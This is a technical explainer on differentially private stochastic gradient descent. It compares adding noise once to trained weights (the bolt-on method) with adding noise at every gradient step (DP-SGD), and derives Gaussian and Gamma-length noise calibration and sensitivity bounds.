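# Differentially private SGD: adding noise to the trained weights or to every gradient step

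## What differential privacy promises about a trained model

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation on personal data depends very little on any one person's record. In machine learning, the result is usually a trained model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps. To give such a model a DP guarantee, developers add random noise either once to the finished weights or at every step.

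The guarantee addresses membership inference attacks, in which someone who obtains the model guesses whether a given record was in the training set. These attacks are possible because training records leave traces in the weights. If the training set is the patient list of a cancer clinic, membership alone discloses a diagnosis. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's errors on that record are closer to the target model's.

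Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran an attack of this kind on language models of up to about a billion weights. On models trained once on each text, as is common in large training runs, the attack scored a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Repeating the texts made the attack more accurate. For a model with 44 million weights, the figure rose from 62% to 74% when the researchers halved the dataset and went through it twice.

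That attack needs only the model's outputs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that access to the weights adds little, because the best attack relies mainly on the model's error. But *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack on the weights themselves, which treats them as approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples and solves for each candidate's share. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that ordinary measures against overfitting remove much of a leading attack's advantage without reducing accuracy, which suggests the danger is smaller than it looks. However, such measurements cover only known attacks.

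Differential privacy (DP) is meant to protect each training record even from a powerful attacker. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the paper that brought DP-SGD to deep neural networks, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole training procedure, has the weights and may even control every training record except the one under attack. Their example is a model stored on a mobile phone, where the phone's owner can inspect the model.

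### The definition

Let $A$ be a training procedure that takes a dataset and returns weights, and call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbouring if they differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Changing one record can raise the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small slack $\delta$. Since $D$ and $D'$ can be swapped, the same limit applies in the other direction. A small epsilon means that the two distributions are nearly the same. The probabilities refer to the randomness of the procedure, so the guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular set of weights, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model.

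Differential privacy requires randomness, because a deterministic algorithm cannot satisfy the definition except in trivial cases (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*). If a procedure always returns $w$ on $D$ and a different $w'$ on $D'$, then $w$ has probability 1 on $D$ and 0 on $D'$, and no finite factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ can bound the ratio of those probabilities.

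When epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, DP limits how much an observer can learn from the weights about whether a particular record was in the dataset. Suppose the observer knows every other record and thinks this one is equally likely to be in or out. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the weights equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of those weights with and without the record. DP keeps that ratio between $1/e$ and $e$, or between 0.37 and 2.72. Even odds can therefore become at most 2.72 to 1, and the observer's belief that the record was included ends between 27% and 73%. An observer who started at 1% cannot get beyond 2.7%.

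The same limit applies to an attacker's error rates. Let $S$ be the set of outputs on which the attacker declares the record present. At epsilon = 1, an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate detects at most 13.6% of true members, since $2.72 \times 5\% = 13.6\%$. Larger values of epsilon give much weaker protection. Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that at epsilon = 5 an initial suspicion of 10% can grow to 94%. These limits assume the worst possible record and the best possible attacker, so real attacks may fall well short of them.

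Even a small delta can allow records to be exposed. A procedure that published each record outright with probability $\delta$, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition. With a million records and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it would expose ten of them on average. *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), therefore repeats the usual advice to set delta far below one divided by the number of records. It adds that common mechanisms, including the one that adds normally distributed noise, do not fail in this catastrophic way. When such a mechanism fails to meet its stated epsilon, it still meets a somewhat larger one.

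Differential privacy limits how much including one person's record in the training data can change the distribution of possible trained models. Perfect privacy would require the model to learn nothing from its data, which would make it useless. Differential privacy therefore still allows the model to learn general facts about a population, even when those facts also apply to that person.

### Neighbouring datasets

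"Differ in one record" has two common meanings, and the two methods of making SGD private started from different ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, use replace-one neighbours, where the datasets have the same size and differ in the record at one position. Abadi and colleagues use add-or-remove neighbours, where one dataset is the other plus one record.

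The choice affects what epsilon means. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of numbers, each between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. They therefore consider a replace-one guarantee roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same epsilon.

A conversion exists in one direction. To replace a record is to remove it and then add another, so the add-or-remove inequality applies twice:

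$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta\big) + \delta = e^{2\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

An add-or-remove guarantee with epsilon = 1 implies a replace-one guarantee with epsilon = 2 and a delta 3.7 times as large. Calculating the replace-one guarantee directly for a specific algorithm often gives a better figure than this general rule, as *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows for DP-SGD.

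The difference also matters in practice. Add-or-remove privacy protects information about whether a person is in the dataset. Someone who already knows that the person is in it, and wants to learn their label or diagnosis, has to distinguish two versions of the record, which is the replace-one problem. Pradhan and colleagues trained thousands of models with DP-SGD, half with a chosen record and half with a substitute, and tried to tell the two groups apart. In several of their settings, they succeeded more often than the add-or-remove epsilon permits, but not more often than the replace-one epsilon permits. The software libraries that most developers use report the add-or-remove epsilon. Epsilons from the bolt-on paper and the DP-SGD literature are therefore comparable only after conversion.

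In both papers a record is a single training example, so a person who contributes several examples gets less protection than the stated epsilon suggests. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case where each user supplies up to 20 examples, and a guarantee of epsilon = 2 per example weakens to epsilon = 40 per user, which gives almost no protection.

### Post-processing

Later processing of a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided that it does not use the original data again. To see why, let $g$ be any function of the weights. Then $g(A(D))$ lands in a set $S$ exactly when $A(D)$ lands in the set of weights that $g$ maps into $S$, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of weights.

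A privacy guarantee for the weights extends to everything computed from them without further use of the training data, including the model's predictions, compressed copies of the model and any attack that starts from the weights. Likewise, if each gradient that SGD uses is private, the weights are private too, because SGD computes them from those gradients without looking at the data again. If a developer does return to the data, for instance to train a second model, the privacy losses from the two releases add up under the rules of composition.

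### Stochastic gradient descent

A loss function $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly a model with weights $w$ does on a training example $z$. The aim of training is to find weights that make the average loss over all $m$ examples small. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell$, gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it.

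To compute the gradient over the full dataset for every move would be slow. SGD instead takes a small group of $b$ examples, the mini-batch $B_t$, averages their gradients and makes the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t; z_i),$$

where the step size $\eta_t$ (also called the learning rate) sets how far the weights move. It then takes the next mini-batch and repeats. One run through the whole training set is a pass, or epoch. With 60,000 examples and mini-batches of 50, a pass takes 1,200 steps, and ten passes take 12,000.

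The version of SGD that Wu and colleagues study goes through the data in a random order, or permutation, so it uses each example exactly once per pass. It can keep the same permutation for all passes or draw a new one each time. For their privacy analysis, Abadi and colleagues instead assume that each step includes each example independently with a fixed probability. The number of examples therefore varies from step to step, and an example may appear several times in one pass or not at all.

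SGD's randomness comes from the initial weights, which developers of neural networks usually draw at random, and from the order or selection of the examples. Together these choices make up the seed. They do not depend on what the records contain, so the algorithm can, for example, draw a permutation of 60,000 positions without reading any record. Once the seed is fixed, the run is a deterministic function of the data. This randomness is separate from noise added for privacy, which ordinary SGD does not include.

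### Four properties of the loss

How far one record can move the weights depends on the shape of the loss function. Wu and colleagues rely on four properties.

- A loss is convex if its surface never dips below any of its tangent planes, which means that every local minimum is also a global one.
- It is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere, rising above each tangent plane by at least $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact.
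- It is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance that the weights move.
- It is $L$-Lipschitz if the loss itself changes by at most $L$ times that distance, so that no gradient is longer than $L$.

Their running example is logistic regression, a simple model that predicts one of two labels, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, from a list of features $x$. Its loss, with a regularisation term that discourages large weights, is

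$$\ell(w; (x, y)) = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y \langle w, x \rangle}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

where $\langle w, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has rescaled the features so that $\|x\| \le 1$. The gradient of the logarithmic term is then $x$ times a number between −1 and 1, and its length cannot exceed 1. Without regularisation ($\lambda = 0$) this gives $L = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$: the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

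Regularisation adds a term $\lambda w$ to the gradient. This term grows with the weights, so $L$ is finite only if the weights are bounded. If $\|w\| \le R$, the constants are $L = 1 + \lambda R$, $\beta = 1 + \lambda$ and $\gamma = \lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.01$ and $R = 10$, they are 1.1, 1.01 and 0.01. The strong convexity comes entirely from the regularisation term. This $\beta$ is larger than necessary, because the curvature of the logarithmic term never exceeds 1/4.

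A developer can work out all of these constants before seeing any data, which makes them usable in a privacy proof. Similar constants are rarely available for neural networks, because their losses are usually not convex and their gradients often have no known upper limit.

### Where the noise can enter

Wu and colleagues run SGD unchanged, use the constants above to bound how far one record could have moved the final weights, and add noise to those weights once. This is output perturbation, and they call their version "bolt-on" because it requires no change to existing training code. Abadi and colleagues considered working only with the final weights but rejected this approach for deep learning. They argue that there is generally no useful, tight description of how the weights depend on the data, and that noise scaled to a worst-case estimate would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, adds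 noise to the gradients at every step, and the privacy guarantee extends to the weights by post-processing because they are computed from the noisy gradients. Both methods must scale the noise to the L2 sensitivity of the quantity it is added to, which is the greatest distance one record can shift that quantity.

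## The Gaussian mechanism: how much noise a given sensitivity requires

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to the result of a computation and releases the sum. The amount of noise depends on epsilon, delta and the L2 sensitivity of the computation.

### L2 sensitivity and the classical rule

Let $f$ be a deterministic function that turns a dataset into a list of $d$ numbers. Its L2 sensitivity is the largest Euclidean distance between its values on two neighbouring datasets:

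$$\Delta = \max_{D \sim D'} \| f(D) - f(D') \| .$$

The maximum covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, however unlikely. For an average of 60,000 vectors, each of length at most 1, the replace-one sensitivity is 2/60,000, because the old vector and its replacement can point in opposite directions.

The mechanism releases $f(D) + Z$, where $Z$ consists of $d$ independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio $\sigma/\Delta$ is the noise multiplier. The classical rule, which Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, prove in an appendix, is that the release is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

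$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1 .$$

For epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the noise multiplier is 9.69. Wu and colleagues use this rule for the version of their method that allows a positive delta.

Many real systems use an epsilon above 1, where the proof of the classical formula does not apply. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) lists an epsilon of 2 for Google's language model VaultGemma and 19.61 for the redistricting data of the 2020 US census. When epsilon is large enough, the formula gives too little noise. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that for large epsilon and any delta of practical interest, $\sigma$ must be at least $\Delta/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, but the classical formula's $\sigma$ shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

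With delta = $10^{-5}$, the classical formula happens to give enough noise until epsilon is a little above 8. At epsilon = 50, the true delta with its noise is about 0.59, which is hardly any protection. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identifies many published studies that used the formula where it gives too little noise.

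### The privacy loss is itself normal

The exact rule starts from the privacy loss, which measures how strongly a particular output $y$ favours one dataset over its neighbour. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two output densities:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \ln \frac{p_D(y)}{p_{D'}(y)} .$$

A loss of 0.5 means the output is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely under $D$ as under $D'$. Since the output is random, the privacy loss is a random variable too.

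For Gaussian noise its distribution is easy to find. The density of the output at $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|y - f(D)\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. Write $v = f(D) - f(D')$ for the shift between the two true values and suppose that the data are $D$, so that $y = f(D) + Z$. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|Z + v\|^2 - \|Z\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\langle Z, v\rangle}{\sigma^2} .$$

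The first term is a constant. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance $\|v\|^2/\sigma^2$. The privacy loss is therefore normal with mean $\eta = \|v\|^2/2\sigma^2$ and variance $2\eta$.

With a noise multiplier of 7.03 and a shift equal to the full sensitivity, the privacy loss has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.142. A loss of 0.5 is rare, since it lies 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. But the privacy loss is normally distributed and has no upper limit, so for any epsilon, some outputs have a loss
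 greater than epsilon. The Gaussian mechanism therefore always needs a positive delta.

### The exact condition

Differential privacy has to hold for every set of outputs, but checking the worst set is enough. That set, $S^*$, contains every output whose privacy loss is at least $\varepsilon$. Adding any other output to $S^*$, or removing one from it, never increases the difference $\Pr[A(D) \in S] - e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D') \in S]$.

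Under $D$, the probability of $S^*$ is the chance that a normal variable with mean $\eta$ and variance $2\eta$ is at least epsilon. Under $D'$, the same log-ratio has mean $-\eta$ and the same variance. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. Both probabilities can be written in terms of $\Phi$, and the difference between the first and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second grows with the length of the shift. The worst case is therefore a shift of length $\Delta$. This gives Balle and Wang's result. Written with the noise multiplier $z = \sigma/\Delta$, it says that the mechanism meets a given epsilon and delta exactly when

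$$\delta \ge \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2z} - \varepsilon z\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2z} - \varepsilon z\right) .$$

The condition holds for every epsilon, including those above 1. It has no closed-form solution for $z$, but binary search finds the smallest valid $z$. Balle and Wang call the resulting mechanism the analytic Gaussian mechanism.

For epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the exact noise multiplier is 7.03, compared with 9.69 under the classical rule. Using the exact value reduces the noise's standard deviation by 27% and its variance by almost half, for the same privacy guarantee.

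The classical proof overestimates the noise by this much for two reasons. It requires the probability of a loss above epsilon to be at most delta, and it estimates that probability with a rough bound on the normal tail. Replacing the rough bound with the true tail lowers the multiplier from 9.69 to 8.65. The subtracted term accounts for the rest of the reduction, to 7.03. At that multiplier, the loss exceeds 0.5 with probability $2.87 \times 10^{-4}$, almost 29 times delta. The probability that the neighbouring dataset produces the same outputs, multiplied by $e^{0.5}$, is $2.77 \times 10^{-4}$, and only the difference of $10^{-5}$ counts towards delta.

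How much the exact rule reduces the noise variance depends on the privacy parameters. In Balle and Wang's numerical comparison, it reduces the variance by a factor of 1.4 or more even when epsilon is close to 1, and by several orders of magnitude as epsilon approaches zero.

### The effect of dimension

The number of weights $d$ does not appear in either rule, because the noise enters the privacy loss only through $\langle Z, v\rangle$, its component along the shift. In directions perpendicular to the shift, the two output distributions are identical, so an observer learns nothing from those directions. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses the same fact to reduce the $d$-dimensional proof to the one-dimensional case. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so one can rotate the axes until the shift lies along a single coordinate.

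The mechanism still has to add noise in every direction, because nobody knows in advance which way a record will move the result. Each of the $d$ coordinates adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared length of the noise vector, so the vector's typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With a noise multiplier of 7.03, that length is about 50 times the sensitivity for a model with 50 weights and about 222,000 times for a model with a billion.

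The length varies little around this value. *Differentially-Private Clustering of Easy Instances* (2021) applies a bound to noisy averages that limits the probability of noise longer than $\sigma(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)})$ to at most $\beta$. For $\beta = 0.001$, the second term adds $3.7\sigma$ in any dimension, which is noticeable for 50 weights but negligible for a billion.

If the loss function is $L$-Lipschitz, adding noise $Z$ to the weights changes the training loss by at most $L\|Z\|$, so the length of the noise limits the damage to the model. Keeping the typical length below 1 requires a sensitivity below 0.02 for a model with 50 weights, and below 0.0000045 for a model with a billion. The bound on the loss is a worst case, and the loss may rise much less if it is flat in most directions.

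Post-processing can remove some of the error. The distribution of the noise is public, so a developer can use it to correct the release without weakening the guarantee. One method that Balle and Wang test is the James–Stein estimator, which multiplies the noisy vector $\hat{y}$ by

$$1 - \frac{(d-2)\sigma^2}{\|\hat{y}\|^2}$$

and so pulls it towards zero. In their experiments on averages of synthetic data, such corrections sometimes reduced the error by orders of magnitude. The gain is largest where the noise swamps the true values, but there the corrected vector is close to zero and contains little of the original information. Shrinking a useless set of weights does not make it a useful one.

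### Gamma-length noise and delta = 0

The main algorithms of Wu and colleagues use a different kind of noise, which achieves delta = 0. Its density is

$$p(\kappa) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\|\kappa\|}{\Delta}\right).$$

The noise vector $\kappa$ points in a uniformly random direction, and its length follows a Gamma distribution with shape $d$ and scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$. In one dimension, $\kappa$ follows the Laplace distribution, the standard noise for releasing a single number with $\delta = 0$.

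The privacy proof is short. For any output $y$, the ratio of the densities under $D$ and $D'$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(\|y - f(D')\| - \|y - f(D)\|\big)}{\Delta}\right).$$

By the triangle inequality, the two distances from $y$ differ by at most $\|f(D) - f(D')\|$, which is at most $\Delta$. The ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every output, so the guarantee holds with $\delta = 0$.

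The disadvantage is that the average length of the noise, $d\Delta/\varepsilon$, grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. Wu and colleagues describe the growth as $d \ln d$ because they use a high-probability upper bound. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) length of both kinds of noise at epsilon = 0.5, in multiples of the sensitivity.

| Dimension $d$ | Gaussian noise, delta = $10^{-5}$ | Gamma-length noise, delta = 0 |
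|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 101 |
| 784 | 197 | 1,569 |
| 1 billion | 222,000 | 2 billion |

In up to 11 dimensions, Gamma-length noise is both shorter and more private than Gaussian noise. It is twice as long at 50 dimensions and 9,000 times as long at a billion. For this reason, Wu and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 784 features to 50 before training.

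The extra length comes from requiring delta = 0, not from the shape of the distribution. The triangle inequality bound covers the worst case, in which the noise points along the shift between the two true values. In high dimensions this case is extremely rare, because a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to that shift, so a small delta can cover it. Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025) calculated how far the same noise can be shrunk when delta is positive in *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism*. At epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the reduced noise had a lower mean squared error than exactly calibrated Gaussian noise, but this advantage disappeared as the dimension grew.

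Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* that, in the limit of large $d$, no additive noise achieves a smaller delta at the same epsilon than Gaussian noise with the same mean squared length. Their theorem requires delta to lie below a threshold, but at epsilon = 1 the threshold is at least 0.65, far above any delta used in practice. The proof does not establish how large $d$ has to be.

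In low dimensions, Wei and colleagues found noise distributions with up to 15% less error than both Gaussian and Gamma-length noise. For a single number, Liu and colleagues roughly halved the expected error by mixing several Gaussian distributions whose centres lie one sensitivity apart. These results give little reason to expect a better noise distribution for models with millions of weights, so any large reduction in error has to come from a smaller sensitivity.

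Gamma-length noise also requires careful implementation. The appendix of the bolt-on paper describes drawing a vector from the unit ball and multiplying it by a Gamma-distributed length with shape $d$. This works only if the vector has length exactly 1, which is probably what the paper means, since it cites a reference on unit vectors. If the vector came from the interior of the ball, the noise density would rise without limit near zero, and no finite epsilon would hold with delta = 0. Joseph and colleagues give a correct method for drawing from the whole ball, which requires a Gamma distribution with shape $d + 1$.

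### Why measured sensitivity is not enough

A developer who cannot calculate the sensitivity can find a lower bound on it by running the computation on many pairs of neighbouring datasets and taking the largest difference between outputs. The true sensitivity may be much higher, because it is the maximum over all possible pairs, including those not tested.

Suppose a developer uses sampled datasets to estimate the sensitivity of the median of 101 numbers between 0 and 1. In every sampled dataset, the numbers cluster around 0.5, and replacing one of them never moves the median by more than 0.01. At a multiplier of 7.03, the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. But a dataset of 50 zeros and 51 ones has a median of 1, and changing one 1 to a 0 moves the median to 0. That shift is about 14 times the standard deviation of the noise, so anyone who sees the output can tell the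 two datasets apart almost with certainty, and the true delta at epsilon = 0.5 is close to 1.

Noise scaled to the local sensitivity, which is measured only around the dataset in use, can itself reveal a record because its amount depends on the private data. For example, in a dataset of 52 zeros and 49 ones, no single replacement can move the median from 0. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, so the mechanism adds no noise and always releases exactly 0. In the neighbouring dataset of 51 zeros and 50 ones, one replacement can move the median to 1, so the mechanism adds noise and almost never releases exactly 0. *Propose, Test, Release* (2020) warns that Laplace and Gaussian noise scaled to local sensitivity carries no privacy guarantee, and develops a more elaborate procedure that accounts for the dependence on the data.

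A numerically computed sensitivity is still valid if the computation bounds the worst case. Chen, Lee and Kifer (2019) do this for a variant of output perturbation in *Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*. Their program starts from known limits on the gradients and curvature of the loss, and updates an upper bound on the distance between two training runs step by step, without comparing models trained on sample data. The final bound holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets that satisfies those limits.

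### Applying the mechanism to weights and to gradients

In output perturbation, $f$ is the entire training run, so the mechanism requires a proven upper bound on the sensitivity of all its steps together. The trained weights are released only once, so the exact rule gives the required noise directly. Bounding the sensitivity is difficult because an early change in the weights affects every later gradient.

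In DP-SGD, $f$ is the sum of the gradients in one mini-batch, computed at weights that are already fixed. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length $C$, so adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most $C$, and replacing one changes it by at most $2C$. These bounds hold for any loss function. But the mechanism runs at every step, so the noise has to be large enough to limit the total privacy loss over thousands of releases.

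## Treating SGD as deterministic: the bolt-on proposal of 2017

Output perturbation for machine learning is older than the bolt-on approach. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2011), Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate added noise to the exact minimiser of a strongly convex training loss. The exact minimiser depends only on the data, not on how an algorithm found it, so its sensitivity is easy to derive.

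Let $F_D(w)$ be the average loss over the $m$ records of $D$, and let $w^*$ be its minimiser. In the neighbouring dataset $D'$, a record $z'$ replaces $z$, and the minimiser is $w'^*$. The gradient of $F_D$ is zero at $w^*$, and $F_{D'}$ differs from $F_D$ in one term only, so

$$\nabla F_{D'}(w^*) = \frac{1}{m}\big(\nabla \ell(w^*; z') - \nabla \ell(w^*; z)\big),$$

which has length at most $2L/m$. Under strong convexity, the gradient of $F_{D'}$ grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from $w'^*$. The two minimisers are therefore at most $2L/(\gamma m)$ apart.

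Training programs stop before they reach the exact minimiser, so the 2011 guarantee does not cover the weights they return. A stopping test can fix this. If the gradient at the returned weights has length at most $h$, those weights lie within $h/\gamma$ of the minimiser, and the sensitivity rises by at most $2h/\gamma$. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the minimiser's sensitivity is 0.02, and $h = 10^{-6}$ adds 1% to it. Iyengar and colleagues use such a threshold in a method that *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation* (Collet, Dadashi and colleagues, 2018) compares with the bolt-on approach. The method adds noise to the training loss, stops once the gradient is short enough, and then adds more noise to the approximate solution.

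SGD is badly suited to such a test because each mini-batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction and progress near the minimum is slow. Wu and colleagues instead bound the sensitivity of whatever weights SGD has reached after a fixed number of passes.

### Fixing the seed

Wu and colleagues begin by calling a randomised algorithm non-adaptive if its random choices do not depend on the values in the data. SGD is non-adaptive if it uses a random permutation or picks a uniformly random position at each step. A variant that favours records with large gradients is not, because changing a record's value changes the odds of drawing it.

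Replace-one neighbours suit this argument because both datasets have $m$ positions, so each permutation has the same probability for both. If one dataset had one more record than the other, their permutations would have different lengths and the two runs could no longer be matched step by step.

Without non-adaptivity, one would have to compare runs on $D$ and $D'$ under different seeds. Different permutations can lead to quite different weights even on identical data, so the bound would be large for reasons unrelated to the changed record. Under the same seed, the two runs start from the same weights and use the same records in the same order, except at one position.

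Write $A(r; D)$ for the weights that SGD returns on $D$ under seed $r$. Suppose that for every seed and every pair of neighbouring datasets,

$$\|A(r; D) - A(r; D')\| \le \Delta .$$

Then adding noise scaled to $\Delta$ makes the release differentially private, even though the seed is random. To prove this, let $p(r)$ be the probability of seed $r$ and $Z$ the added noise. For any set $S$ of weights,

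$$\Pr[A(r; D) + Z \in S] = \sum_r p(r)\, \Pr_Z[A(r; D) + Z \in S] .$$

For a fixed seed, $A(r; \cdot)$ is a deterministic function with sensitivity at most $\Delta$, so the ordinary guarantee for additive noise applies to each term:

$$\Pr_Z[A(r; D) + Z \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr_Z[A(r; D') + Z \in S] + \delta .$$

Multiplying by $p(r)$ and adding over all seeds gives

$$\sum_r p(r) \Pr_Z[A(r; D) + Z \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \sum_r p(r) \Pr_Z[A(r; D') + Z \in S] + \delta .$$

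The sum on the right is the probability of $S$ under $D'$, because each seed has the same probability $p(r)$ for both datasets. The proof uses non-adaptivity in this step. Because the bound holds for each seed separately, the proof does not rely on the seed's randomness for privacy and would still hold if an attacker knew the seed.

It remains to find $\Delta$, the furthest that two runs with the same seed can drift apart.

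### What one gradient step does to the gap

Consider first a step in which both runs use the same record. Let $G(w) = w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; z)$ be the weights after the step, and let $u = \nabla \ell(w; z) - \nabla \ell(w'; z)$ be the difference between the two gradients. Expanding the square gives

$$\|G(w) - G(w')\|^2 = \|w - w'\|^2 - 2\eta \langle u, w - w' \rangle + \eta^2 \|u\|^2 .$$

For a convex, $\beta$-smooth loss, a standard inequality says that $\langle u, w - w' \rangle \ge \|u\|^2/\beta$. Hence

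$$\|G(w) - G(w')\|^2 \le \|w - w'\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac{2}{\beta} - \eta\Big)\|u\|^2 ,$$

and the step never moves the two weight vectors apart as long as $\eta \le 2/\beta$.

With a single weight, if the loss has curvature $c$ between 0 and $\beta$, a shared step multiplies the gap between the runs by $1 - \eta c$. This factor lies between −1 and 1 when $\eta \le 2/\beta$, so the gap cannot grow. With a step of $3/\beta$, the factor at curvature $\beta$ is −2, and the gap doubles in size every time. If the loss is also $\gamma$-strongly convex and $\eta \le 1/\beta$, the factor is at most $1 - \eta\gamma$, and every shared step shrinks the gap.

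At the changed position, one run uses $z$ and the other $z'$. Write $G'$ for the step that uses $z'$. The new gap splits into two parts:

$$G(w) - G'(w') = \big[G(w) - G(w')\big] + \eta\big[\nabla \ell(w'; z') - \nabla \ell(w'; z)\big] .$$

The first part is a shared step, which does not increase the gap. Neither gradient is longer than $L$, so the second part, which comes from the changed record, adds at most $2\eta L$ to the gap, where $\eta$ is the step size.

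This recursion comes from *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which studies why models trained with SGD do well on new data. The paper bounds the distance between two runs, averaged over SGD's random choices. Privacy requires a bound for the worst pair of datasets, and Wu and colleagues get one by using the permutation, which fixes how often the changed record can appear.

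### From one step to the whole run

Let $g_t$ be the distance between the two runs after step $t$, with $g_0 = 0$. For now, each step uses a single record, so one pass takes $m$ steps and $k$ passes take $T = km$ steps.

In the convex case, $g_t \le g_{t-1}$ at every shared step and $g_t \le g_{t-1} + 2L\eta$ when SGD reaches the changed record. A permutation reaches it exactly once per pass, so after $k$ passes

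$$g_T \le 2kL\eta .$$

This bound grows with every pass and does not contain $m$, so more data reduces the noise only if the developer also chooses a smaller step size. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues set $\eta = 1/\sqrt{m}$, which gives a sensitivity of $2kL/\sqrt{m}$.

Other schedules follow by adding up the step sizes at the changed record. For $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t + m^c))$ with $0 \le c < 1$, the bound is

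$$\frac{4L}{\beta}\Big(\frac{1}{m^c} + \frac{1 + \ln k}{m}\Big) .$$

The paper gives $\ln k$ where it should give $1 + \ln k$, since $\ln k$ is slightly smaller than the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(k-1)$ in its proof. The first pass contributes nearly all of this total because later steps are tiny.

For strongly convex losses, the second algorithm uses the step size $\eta_t = \min(1/\beta, 1/(\gamma t))$. Once $t$ is at least $\beta/\gamma$, a shared step multiplies the gap by at most $1 - \eta_t\gamma = (t-1)/t$. If SGD reaches the changed record at such a step $s$, it adds at most $2L/(\gamma s)$, and the remaining steps shrink that amount to

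$$\frac{2L}{\gamma s} \cdot \frac{s}{s+1} \cdot \frac{s+1}{s+2} \cdots \frac{T-1}{T} = \frac{2L}{\gamma T} .$$

The position $s$ cancels. An early record moves the weights further, but later steps wear away more of its effect. Records that SGD reaches before step $\beta/\gamma$ obey the same limit: they add at most $2L/\beta$, and the later shrinkage multiplies this by at most $\beta/(\gamma T)$. Each of the $k$ passes contributes at most $2L/(\gamma T) = 2L/(\gamma k m)$, so together

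$$g_T \le \frac{2L}{\gamma m} .$$

The number of passes has cancelled as well, and the result equals the sensitivity of the exact minimiser.

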